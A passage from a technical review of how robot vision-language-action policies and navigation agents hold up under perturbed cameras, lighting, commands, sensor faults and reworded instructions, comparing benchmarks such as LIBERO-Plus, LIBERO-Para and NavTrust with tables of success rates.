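$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

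The gap is negative exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} < \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \cdot \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}},$$

that is, when the policy retains less of its performance under both perturbations than the two separate retention figures multiplied together would predict.

Changing the background and camera together has the largest effect. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of episodes with no changes, 85.75% with a new background and 57.3% with a new camera, so it retained 0.88 and 0.59 of its clean success rate. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.52, which predicts a success rate of 50.6% with both changes. The actual rate was 37.7%, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is about −0.016.

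All 15 pairs had a negative gap, and 12 of the gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level. The shortfall in success rate ranged from about 3 to 13 percentage points. Multiplying the separate results therefore gives a usable but optimistic first estimate for a pair.

Fei and colleagues attribute the gap to entangled internal representations, but a simpler mechanism would also produce it. If a grasp tolerates an error of 2 cm and each perturbation shifts the gripper by 1.5 cm in the same direction, either one alone is harmless, but together they cause a miss. This would happen even if the model's representations of the two perturbations were not entangled. The interaction itself is convincing because differences between tasks should have the opposite effect. If the same difficult tasks fail under both perturbations, the failures overlap, and joint success is higher than the product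 of the separate success rates.

### Occlusion, delays and faulty readings

LIBERO-Plus leaves out many faults that a working robot can develop, such as a late command or a wrong reading of the gripper's position. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on 22 perturbations, each at three strengths, of the images, the instruction, the arm's readings of its own position, the commands and the scene. Each policy ran 13,200 perturbed episodes and 200 clean ones. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean episodes and 39.7% to 62.7% of perturbed ones.

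Occlusion, which covers part of the image with an opaque shape, reduced success the most. On average, the policies retained 32.7% of their clean success with occlusion, 39.1% with errors in the gripper's reported position, 45.9% with motion blur and 47.7% with delayed commands. Results differed widely between policies. With motion blur, TBD-VLA retained 68.6% of its clean success and UniVLA retained 2.3%.

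The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent at each strength. Its clean rate was 97.0%.

| Perturbation (mild / medium / strong) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (10% / 20% / 40% of the image) | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 |
| Camera moved (up to 5° and 1 cm / 10° and 3 cm / 15° and 5 cm) | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| Defocus blur (0.5 / 1.7 / 4 pixels) | 72.5 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Commands delayed (1 / 3 / 5 steps) | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
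| Gripper-position error (typically 1 / 3 / 5 cm, plus rotation) | 68.5 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| Brightness changed (by 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.75) | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Extra objects (1 / 3 / 5) | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

Something other than the perturbations probably lowered these scores. Even the most harmless changes lowered π0.5's score by at least 21 points, including JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible. Adding more objects raised its success, although clutter should make a task harder, if it matters at all.

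The limit of 220 steps per episode may be one cause, since LIBERO's Long tasks often take more. If π0.5 ran out of time on every Long task and did as well as usual on the other three task sets, it would score about 73%, close to its results under many of the mild perturbations. But the clean runs supposedly had the same limit, and the limit wouldn't explain why π0.5 scored 93% with five extra objects.

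Comparing perturbation strengths with one another is safer than comparing them with the clean runs. On that comparison, brightness makes no difference to π0.5, while blur, occlusion and a moved camera clearly do. The model's score fell 37 points when the camera shift increased from 5° to 15°. This is better evidence about small camera movements than the pooled LIBERO-Plus scores, because a careless reinstallation could easily turn a camera by 15° and displace it by 5 cm.

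Delays hurt every policy more than lost commands did. π0.5 succeeded in 72.5% of episodes when a fifth of its commands were lost, compared with 35.0% when every command came five steps late. A lost command briefly pauses the arm, and the policy can make up the distance later. A delay makes every movement late, including the closing of the gripper.

π0.5 also did worse with wrong information about the arm's own position than with none. It succeeded 70.5% of the time when all of that information was set to zero, more than twice its success rate when the reading of the gripper's position had large errors. OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA relied on the information far more and almost always failed without it.

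### Why another study found images less fragile

In their RobustVLA tests, Guo and colleagues found that actions were the most fragile part of a VLA and that π0 still completed 62.6% of episodes with perturbed images. That seems hard to reconcile with its 15.8% success rate under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes, even allowing for the doubts about π0's run.

Guo and colleagues degrade, rotate or shift the finished picture, whereas LIBERO-Plus moves the camera. Rotating a picture moves everything in it together, but moving the camera changes the perspective, so near objects shift more than distant ones, some surfaces disappear and others come into view. Guo and colleagues also didn't change the arm's starting pose, which, along with camera position, gives the lowest scores in LIBERO-Plus.

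The LIBERO-Plus tests and those by Guo and colleagues broadly agree where they overlap. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 kept a success rate of about 79% under both poor image quality and changed lighting. Guo and colleagues found that motion blur, lighting changes and extra objects did little harm.

LIBERO-Plus contains no perturbed commands, so its results can't contradict the claim that actions are the most fragile part. *LIBERO-MOR* does include them, and its seven policies were hurt more by perturbed images, retaining 55.4% of their clean success, compared with 60.8% under perturbed commands.

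### How newer policies score

The best policies of 2026 do much better on LIBERO-Plus than those of 2025. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 89.6% and *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8%, two of the highest published scores without training on the benchmark's own data. The table compares them with older policies and with two whose scores are less even, Fast-WAM and the policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026). All figures are success rates in percent on the released benchmark, and the total includes tasks with reworded instructions.

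| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (original run) | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 69.6 |
| π0.5 (three published results) | 75.4–85.4 | 60.3–77.5 | 91.5–96.9 | 81.4–85.7 |
| Fast-WAM | 16.4 | 44.5 | 78.2 | 51.5 |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 69.2 |
| E0.5 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 98.5 | 88.8 |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 89.6 |

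*ΔWAM*, *ViewDreamer* (Mao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) and *Drop-Then-Recovery* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) report the three results for π0.5. These differ by up to 17 points for the starting pose, so small differences between policies in such tables mean little.

Moderate changes no longer push the success rates of the leading policies below 30%, but the ranking of changes by difficulty mostly still holds. E0.5 is still weakest when the camera or starting pose changes. The same is true of a policy in *RoboSeed* (2026), which scored 65.7% with camera changes and 60.8% with new starting poses, but about 95% under new lighting. Leap-VLA is an exception, with a good camera score but only 53.5% under new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. Its developers suspect that it relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images.

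A high overall score can also hide a large increase in failures. In Mao and colleagues' results, π0.5 failed in 3.1% of clean LIBERO episodes and in 21.6% of those with a changed camera, about seven times as often.

Many newer policies are world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compared a policy that predicts only actions with four ways of adding such prediction, and all four raised success on LIBERO-Plus. However, success rates can differ widely between world-action models. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports 78.3% for its own policy and 51.5% for Fast-WAM, although both build on the same video model.

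Policies that accept different numbers of cameras don't necessarily work well when a camera is moved. *X-World* (2026), one such policy, scores 76.5% overall but only 52.6% under camera changes. Mao and colleagues let the camera views exchange information inside their model, which raised success from 24.6% to 44.1% when the outside camera had moved more than 30° around the scene.

The amount of training data also matters. According to *Flex-π* (2026), a rival policy from the Qwen family falls to 78.3% without its pretraining on about 38,100 hours of data. Flex-π scored 10.3 points higher than this version without pretraining, and used one seventy-sixth as much pretraining data as the full Qwen policy, so a high score doesn't depend only on the amount of data.

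Some published LIBERO-Plus totals aren't comparable. Training on LIBERO-Plus data makes the test much easier. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), it raised the camera score from 58.1% to 95.4%. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) excludes one rival, UniWAM, because it was trained on such data. ΔWAM reports a total of 87.8% for its own policy, but its scores for the seven kinds of perturbation average only about 83% when weighted by the number of variants in each.

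The gains on LIBERO-Plus also do not carry over reliably to other tests. *ΔWAM* reports results for RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same kinds of change to simulated two-armed robots. Under camera changes, π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 45.6%, down from 78.4% without perturbation. LingBot-VA fell from 92.1% to 28.9%, and ΔWAM's own policy fell from 92.2% to 19.1%.

Mao and colleagues trained policies only on clean RoboTwin scenes, then tested them in randomised ones. π0.5's success rate fell from 70.7% to 46.0%, and FastWAM's from 77.8% to 1.9%.

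Lighting may also matter more on real robots than in simulation. Sun and colleagues trained π0.5 to sort parcels with a real arm. It succeeded in 75% of attempts under normal light and 50% under green light, though they made only 20 attempts under green light. In *ΔWAM*, π0.5's average progress score on a task of moving ingredients fell from 0.73 to 0.10 under green light, and to the same level with a new tabletop. Each of those averages covers three trials, but both drops under green light are much larger than the few points π0.5 loses under new lighting on LIBERO-Plus.

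## Robot arms when the instruction is reworded

LIBERO-Plus also rewords the instruction, and Fei and colleagues conclude that VLAs are "largely insensitive" to such changes. In *LIBERO-Para*, however, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that rewording lowered the success rates of all seven policies they tested, by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points.

The studies differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Fei and colleagues found that rewording lowered the success rates of ten policies by an average of 25.3 percentage points, which is within LIBERO-Para's range. Only new backgrounds had a smaller average effect, but a 25-point drop still means one extra failure in every four episodes. The losses ranged from 14.0 points for a version of OpenVLA-OFT to 49.7 for the older OpenVLA.

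The two benchmarks also reword instructions differently. According to *See What Matters* (2026), LIBERO-Plus adds distracting context or changes how much reasoning an instruction requires. LIBERO-Para uses only paraphrases.

### Tasks that the scene gives away

Fei and colleagues attribute the small drops to policies that ignore their instructions. Their main evidence is that OpenVLA-OFT still completed LIBERO's Object tasks when they deleted the instruction. But training includes no blank instructions, so a policy may follow language normally and revert to a default behavior only when the text is missing.

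Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, avoided this problem by giving the policy a valid instruction from another task in the same set. The scene and the test for success stayed the same, so a policy could succeed only if it didn't need the right words. They define the share of success that depends on the instruction as

$$\text{language share} = \frac{S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{correct}}},$$

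where $S_{\text{correct}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are the success rates with the correct and the wrong instruction.

OpenVLA-OFT's language share was 2% on the Object tasks and 100% on the Goal tasks. Each Object scene has one usual target, and the policy still fetched it 96% of the time when the instruction named something else. The ten Goal tasks share one scene with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and a few other items, so the policy can tell which task to do only from the instruction. All three policies in the study scored zero on the Goal tasks when given the wrong instruction.

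LIBERO-Plus pools all four task sets, while LIBERO-Para uses only Goal, which explains much of the contradiction. Fei and colleagues report that deleting the instruction caused a significant drop in performance only on the Long tasks. This is puzzling because a policy without an instruction has no obvious way to choose among the Goal tasks.

A low language share limits the harm that rewording can do. If a paraphrase is no more misleading than an instruction for a different task, it can lower the score by at most $S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{wrong}}$. In Li and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 10.4 points and π0.5's by 7.2 points on Goal, with no clear drop on the other sets. OpenVLA, whose language share was at least 97% on every set, lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points. But a high share doesn't always lead to a loss. Paraphrases didn't lower π0.5's score on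 the Object tasks, even though 67% of its success there depended on the instruction.

Ide and colleagues confirmed that policies can follow language when the task requires it. On Goal, they replaced each episode's instruction with one from a different task. The policies completed the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes, and none ever completed the original one.

Irrelevant words in an instruction can make a robot policy fail more often. Adding two neutral words to the normal Goal instruction lowered SmolVLA's success rate by 61.6 percentage points. On the Object tasks, adding 32 neutral words reduced SmolVLA's success rate to 0.4%. The same change lowered π0.5's rate by 16.4 points, and the rates of five other models changed by no more than 5.8 points.

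Unfamiliar text can disturb even a policy that barely needs the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced instructions with random sentences, and π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object tasks and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the VLA GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 61% to 62% of episodes at all three strengths of paraphrasing, but with typos its success fell from 61.0% at the mildest strength to 42.5% at the strongest. *LIBERO-PRO* had earlier reported that policies' outputs stayed the same when the instruction was corrupt or meaningless, but these later tests don't support this as a general rule.

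When Jiang and colleagues replaced only the object names with random nouns, π0.5 still completed 81.5% of the Goal episodes. The remaining words are enough to identify five of the ten tasks. For example, only one instruction begins with "turn on". Three of the others become "put the … on the …" and two become "put the … on top of the …", so a policy that relied on these words alone could complete about 70% at best. π0.5 exceeded that, so the replacements probably left other clues, such as the length of an object's name. π0.5 can evidently recognise many of these instructions by their pattern.

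### How LIBERO-Para varies the wording

LIBERO-Para replaces the ten Goal instructions with 4,092 paraphrases and changes nothing else. It varies the wording of the action and the object independently. There are ten ways to reword the action: three change individual words, two change the sentence structure, and five make the request indirect, for example by turning it into a question or a hint. There are three ways to reword the object, which either add a word or replace the name, as when "stove" becomes "cooktop". Together with the 30 combinations of the two, these make 43 types of paraphrase. Of the 4,092 paraphrases, 870 reword only the action, 259 only the object, and 2,963 both.

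A plain success rate counts an easy paraphrase as much as a hard one, so Kim and colleagues also weight each paraphrase by its distance from the original. Let $o_1,\dots,o_n$ be the content words of the original, $p_1,\dots,p_m$ those of the paraphrase, and $e(\cdot)$ a word's embedding. The keyword similarity matches each original word with the closest word in the paraphrase:

$$S_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\cos\big(e(o_i), e(p_j)\big).$$

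The structural similarity compares the two sentences' grammatical trees, $T_O$ and $T_P$. The tree edit distance TED is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other, and $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree:

$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T_O,T_P)}{|T_O|+|T_P|}.$$

The paraphrase distance combines the two, with $\alpha = 0.5$ by default:

$$\mathrm{PD} = 1 - \big(\alpha S_K + (1-\alpha) S_T\big).$$

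With $y_i = 1$ if the policy succeeds on paraphrase $i$ and 0 if it fails, the score for the whole benchmark is

$$\text{PRIDE} = 100\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{PD}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_i}.$$

If a test has two paraphrases, with distances of 0.1 and 0.4, and the policy succeeds only on the one at 0.1, its success rate is 50% but its PRIDE score is 20.

The fourth column of the table gives the drop in success in percentage points, and the fifth gives that drop as a percentage of the policy's success on the original instructions.

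| Policy | Original wording (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Drop (points) | Share of success lost (%) | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 23 | 69.2 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 27 | 65.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 34 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four sets | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 34 | 56.3 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 37 | 52.7 |
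| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 53 | 36.1 |
| π0.5, only the action module trained | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 32.0 |

Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks made almost no difference, presumably because each task still came with a single fixed instruction. Freezing π0.5's vision-language part, which might have preserved its general knowledge of language, made the model worse on both the original instructions and the paraphrases. Some newer policies do better. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, success on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%, and UnifoLM-VLA-0 scored highest.

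Kim and colleagues conclude that object names are the main weakness. Replacing the name, even with a common synonym such as "range" for "stove", lowered success by 19.8 to 51.0 points compared with instructions that kept it. Turning the instruction into a question or a hint also lowered success, to an average of about 48% across the policies, compared with 82.7% when the action wording stayed the same.

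The importance of object names also helps explain why Li and colleagues found smaller losses on the same tasks. They told the language model that wrote their paraphrases to preserve every object reference. Under this restriction, OpenVLA lost 14.8 points on the Spatial tasks with synonyms and 48.0 with restructured sentences. One of the researchers judged that 32% of the paraphrases they tested changed the task, but excluding these barely affected the losses.

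Most failures in LIBERO-Para involved more than a clumsy grasp. Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each failed episode with the average path in successful ones. In 79.5% to 95.5% of failures, the failed path was farther from that average than any successful path was. They infer that the policy misidentified the task. This is plausible, but an arm that stalls or wanders would also stray from the usual path.

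### A policy that ignores its instructions

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the instruction outside LIBERO, on 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. Four of the benchmark's 19 perturbations replace the instruction with a paraphrase, an instruction for another task, random English words or nothing. They trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller policy, on 100 demonstrations per task and ran 200 episodes for each combination of task and perturbation.

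Paraphrasing the instruction lowered π0.5's success rate by 19.2 percentage points with one arm and 24.0 with two. ACT's fell by 0.3 and 0.6 points, respectively. These averages include only tasks that the policy completed at least 10% of the time without perturbation.

The relative losses look much larger. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 63.6% of its successes when the instruction was paraphrased, 72.2% when it was removed, 87.8% when it was replaced with another task's instruction and 91.2% when it was replaced with random words. Paraphrasing the instruction was almost as harmful as removing it. However, π0.5 averaged only 12.6% success on these tasks before any perturbation. Its much smaller relative loss in LIBERO-Para suggests that poor training on the Colosseum tasks contributed to these losses.

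None of the four language changes had much effect on ACT, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores the instruction. The objects in view usually reveal the task, so the model can succeed without using the instruction.

### Is the task still represented inside the model?

Jiang and colleagues asked whether a policy that fetches the wrong object no longer retains the name of the right one. They changed the instruction to request another object that was visible and within reach. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the arm went for each object.

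| Setting | Policy | Object now requested | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Object tasks | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| LIBERO Object tasks | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| LIBERO Object tasks | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LIBERO Object tasks | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot, six scenes | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot, six scenes | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Jiang and colleagues found that the requested object could still be identified from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the states at the positions of the instruction's words. The probes identified the object almost perfectly, both before and after the models were trained on these tasks.

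The probe's success shows only that the model did not completely lose the name. The states come from the instruction, which contains the name, so a probe could succeed even if the model had never connected the word with an object in the picture. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the model's attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action through the model's attention layers. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on the two-armed RoboTwin tasks and 9.7% on the real robot. This share is a poor measure of how much the instruction controls the action, because it hardly varies within LIBERO, whereas Li and colleagues found that π0.5's dependence on the instruction ranged from 27% to 100% between task sets.

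Training on the robot tasks is a likely cause of the wrong choices. Before this training, instructions that named the same object produced similar internal states in π0.5. Afterwards, the states in the middle layers were grouped mainly by scene. This is consistent with the policy having learned to associate each scene with one target, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

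Training on robot data can also weaken the information about an object that a model encodes in the words for it. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) compared seven VLAs with the VLMs they came from. Probes applied to the words for the object were worse at reading 11 of 12 properties, including fragility and mass, in the VLAs than in the VLMs, though still better than chance.

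*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) studies paraphrases of the Goal instructions and argues that VLAs retain the correct task but that the action module misuses it. To test this, Yin and Zhang compared the action a policy predicted for a paraphrase with its actions for all ten original instructions. The closest match was the correct task 94.1% of the time for π0.5, 67.5% for VLA-Adapter and 51.6% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. The actions therefore still contain information about the task, although SmolVLA's were closest to those for a wrong task almost half the time.

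VLA-Adapter uses a VLM to read the image and instruction, and a separate module to compute the action. Yin and Zhang gave the model a paraphrased instruction, but replaced the VLM output that feeds the last block of the action module with the output from the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows where the wording affects the action, but not that the model had preserved the paraphrase's meaning, because the replacement output already contained information about the correct task.

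A second experiment is better evidence that the meaning survives rewording. Using eight tasks, Yin and Zhang found 32 directions in which the VLM's output shifts when the wording changes. They removed those directions from its output for the other two tasks. This roughly halved the gap between the actions for original and reworded instructions, while removing 32 random directions did not. Success rose from 55% to 90%, though in only 20 episodes. Because the directions came from other tasks, removing them couldn't have added information about what to do in these two.

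For VLA-Adapter, a paraphrase often preserves the task but shifts the signal in a way the action module can't handle. The evidence for other designs is weaker. Replacing the output of the best single layer closed 96.8% of the gap between actions in VLA-Adapter, but only 31.3% in π0.5 and 10.5% in SmolVLA.

### Repairs for language

One possible remedy that needs no retraining is to rephrase the instruction several ways, run the policy on each version, and carry out the action closest to the others. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks. The policy succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the original instruction and 47.6% with one paraphrase. Choosing among the actions for three paraphrases raised the success rate to 53.2%, which is not clearly better than using one.

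To see why, let the action for paraphrase $k$ be $a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is a correct action, $b_k$ a consistent error caused by the wording and $\varepsilon_k$ independent random noise. The expected squared error of the average of $K$ actions is

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon_k\rVert^2.$$

More paraphrases reduce the noise term, but they reduce the first term only if the errors $b_k$ point in different directions and cancel. OpenVLA's errors evidently didn't cancel enough.

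Training on paraphrases worked much better. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on the same demonstrations, with 210 phrasings of the ten instructions. The retrained policy succeeded in 83.6% of episodes, both with paraphrases from the training set and with phrasings it had never seen. A control that received the same extra training with only the original instructions succeeded in 50.8% and 56.4% of episodes, respectively. The policy trained on paraphrases still depended on the instruction, since it succeeded in only 2.8% of episodes when given another task's instruction.

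Yin and Zhang's method, re-binding, changes the model and uses no paraphrases. A separate language model, T5, reads the instruction without seeing the image. In VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, the original VLM receives the sentence "perform the task" in place of the instruction, so the policy has to rely on T5 for it. The action module then learns from scratch to combine T5's output with the image. Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter while still giving the VLM the instruction raised success on LIBERO-Para only from 46.8% to 47.3%.

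Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a small policy that keeps language and vision separate until the action module. They report that paraphrasing lowered its score by only one point, from 92% to 91%, but that test used one paraphrase per task. On the full LIBERO-Para benchmark, ParaVLA scored 72.5%.

*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) keeps the wording of the instruction from reaching the part that controls the arm. A text encoder converts the instruction into six codes, each from a list of 32. A planner uses these codes and the camera images to choose a sequence of movements, and a third module turns the movements into motor commands. Two phrasings that produce the same codes are therefore identical to the rest of the system.

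The table compares success rates in percent. The first seven rows are Yin and Zhang's results and the last is Arora and colleagues'.

| Policy | Trained on paraphrases | Original wording | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | no | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| SmolVLA with re-binding | no | 78.0 | 49.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | no | 98.2 | 46.8 |
| VLA-Adapter with re-binding | no | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| π0.5 | no | 93.0 | 73.6 |
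| π0.5 with re-binding | no | 91.0 | 75.6 |
| ParaVLA | no | 92.0 | 72.5 |
| CoBoVLA | yes | 91.4 | 81.1 |

CoBoVLA's lead over the others is partly due to its training data. Its text encoder learned from 27,222 paraphrases of LIBERO instructions and recombinations of them. Arora and colleagues removed the 74 that exactly matched a test instruction, but close variants may have remained. The data don't explain the whole lead, because SmolVLA trained on the same paraphrases and scored only 36.5%, compared with CoBoVLA's 78.5% on matching episodes.

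CoBoVLA succeeded in 91.0% of episodes when its encoder produced the same codes for the paraphrase as for the original instruction, and in 27.2% when it didn't. Together with the overall score of 81.1%, these figures imply that the encoder produced matching codes for about 84% of the paraphrases. A perfect encoder would therefore raise the score to about 91%, and the remaining failures would come from planning and movement.

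Differences in test software make scores from separate studies hard to compare. Some copies of LIBERO take the instruction from a file that rewords five of the ten Goal tasks. On those five, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 episodes with the standard wording and 11 of 50 with the reworded instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reports a LIBERO-Para score of 82.2% for UnifoLM-VLA-0, which was not trained on the benchmark. That is above the 81.1% that Arora and colleagues call the highest reported score.

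There is little evidence that these repairs work on real robots. In a pilot, Yin and Zhang tested VLA-Adapter on six tasks that all started from the same arrangement of four objects. With re-binding, it succeeded in 50% of trials with the original instructions and 40% with paraphrases. Without re-binding, it made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. Because it failed even with the original wording, the pilot shows that re-binding helped the robot tell the tasks apart, but not how much re-binding reduced sensitivity to rewording.

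## Navigation under degraded sensors and reworded directions

A robot arm usually has its target in view from the start, while a mobile robot may have to reach a mug several rooms away. The mobile robot therefore needs some record of where it has been and a way to judge where it can drive. To judge where it can drive, many navigation systems use a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface. The harm from a dark image or a reworded direction depends on which part of the system uses it.

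### Where a perturbation enters

LM-Nav finds its way with a map made of photographs. To build one, Shah, Osiński and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Nav*, drove a small robot around each outdoor test area by hand. Each photograph became a point on a graph, and a navigation model estimated how many time steps the robot would need to travel between points. When a user gives directions, GPT-3 turns them into an ordered list of landmarks $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, such as "stop sign" and "white building". CLIP scores how well each photograph fits each landmark, and a search picks the route with the highest total

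$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CLIP}(v_{t_i}, \ell_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j} D(v_j, v_{j+1}).$$

Here $v_{t_i}$ is the photograph that stands for landmark $i$, $D$ is the number of steps between neighbouring points on the route, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each step.

Suppose two photographs might show the right stop sign. The correct one has a CLIP score of 26 and is 40 steps away, while the wrong one has a score of 25 and is 90 steps away. Subtracting $\alpha = 0.05$ per step gives totals of 24 and 20.5. If underexposure lowers the correct photograph's score by 2, the wrong sign would have the higher CLIP score, but the correct one would still have the higher total, 22 to 20.5. If the score falls by 4 instead, the correct sign's total drops to 20 and the robot goes to the wrong sign.

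When Shah and colleagues dropped the distance term and had the search take the best-scoring photograph for each landmark, the share of successful plans fell from 90% to 60% in a small area and from 80% to 20% in a large one. For "blue dumpster", this simpler search chose a picture of a blue truck with an orange trailer.

The robot completed 80% of 20 instructions according to the published table, but the text gives 85%, which matches the average share of successful plans. Shah and colleagues attribute the failures to landmarks that CLIP missed, and name fire hydrants and underexposed images as difficult cases. A bad photograph in the map can spoil every later trip that needs that landmark, whereas the live camera images go only to the navigation model.

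LM-Nav uses only the list of landmarks that GPT-3 extracts from the directions, so rewording the directions matters only if it changes that list. Shah and colleagues found the lists reliable under small changes to the prompt. But LM-Nav would also ignore instructions that aren't landmarks, such as a request to drive slowly past a dog.

*VLFM* (Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues, 2023) uses depth and colour images to search for an object in a building it has no map of. It uses the depth images to build an overhead map of obstacles and to find frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored space. The VLM BLIP-2 scores how well each colour image fits a sentence such as "Seems like there is a bed ahead." The software writes that score onto the part of the map in the camera's view, and the robot heads for the frontier with the highest value. Object detectors search the colour images for the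 target, and the depth image then gives its position. In simulation, the policy that drives the robot uses depth and the relative position of its destination, but no colour images.

A single bad colour image has a limited effect on this map, because VLFM averages the scores from overlapping views:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{c_{\text{now}}\,v_{\text{now}} + c_{\text{old}}\,v_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{now}} + c_{\text{old}}}.$$

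The weight $c$ is 1 at the centre of the view and falls to 0 at the left and right edges. When Yokoyama and colleagues overwrote old scores instead of averaging them, success on one set of buildings fell from 52.5% to 44.5%, even with clean images.

End-to-end video models don't divide the work this way. *NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a VLA that receives only colour video and an instruction and writes out the next action, such as how far to drive or turn. It has no depth camera, map or odometry (a record of the robot's own movement). It has to use the same images to identify places, judge distances and track how much of the route is complete, so blur can disrupt all three. A blurred frame also stays in the model's input as part of the video history, though it is compressed from 64 general-purpose embeddings to 4 once it is no longer the current frame.

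*Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the successor to NaVid, predicts four actions at once, each a 25 cm move forward, a 30° turn or a stop. If the robot carries out all four, a wrong set can take it a metre off course or turn it by 120°.

### What NavTrust changes, and by how much

*RobustNav* (2021) was an early benchmark for navigation under corrupted inputs. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found large performance losses under visual and motion corruptions but focused on colour images and the robot's dynamics. Their own benchmark, NavTrust, also tests depth-camera faults and changes to the instruction.

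NavTrust tests seven agents in simulated buildings. ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow written directions from two datasets, R2R and RxR. VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL search for a named object. All seven appeared between 2023 and 2025, so the results don't cover newer systems such as *Robostral Navigate* (2026).

Jiang and colleagues chose severity settings of 0.6 out of 1 for R2R and 0.5 for the other tests to cause "significant but realistic degradation", so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of the smallest changes. The same setting also has different effects depending on the corruption. Defocus softens edges, whereas "foreign object" puts a black disc over the centre of the picture, which can hide the doorway the robot needs, and "black-out" replaces entire frames at random.

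Defocus, lens flare and spatter on the lens lowered success by about 6 to 7 percentage points on average. Low light with sensor noise lowered NaVid's success by about 29 points on R2R and PSL's by 31. Black-out lowered success by 22 to 27 points for the three agents without a depth camera, compared with 15 for ETPNav and none for L3MVN. Jiang and colleagues write these losses as percentages, but they are probably percentage points, which fit ETPNav's overall retention under changed instructions much better.

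Agents with depth cameras reportedly cope better with poor colour images, but ETPNav and WMNav also use panoramic images, which may account for part of their advantage.

### Why VLFM tolerates bad images but not bad depth

VLFM retained 0.94 of its clean success rate under image corruption, the highest score of the seven agents. Uni-NaVid retained 0.64 and NaVid 0.62 on RxR. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the depth readings instead, VLFM's success rate fell from 50% to 0%. The table shows success rates in percent for the four agents that use depth.

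| Depth corruption | VLFM | L3MVN | WMNav | ETPNav (RxR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| Random noise | 0 | 2 | 49 | 53 |
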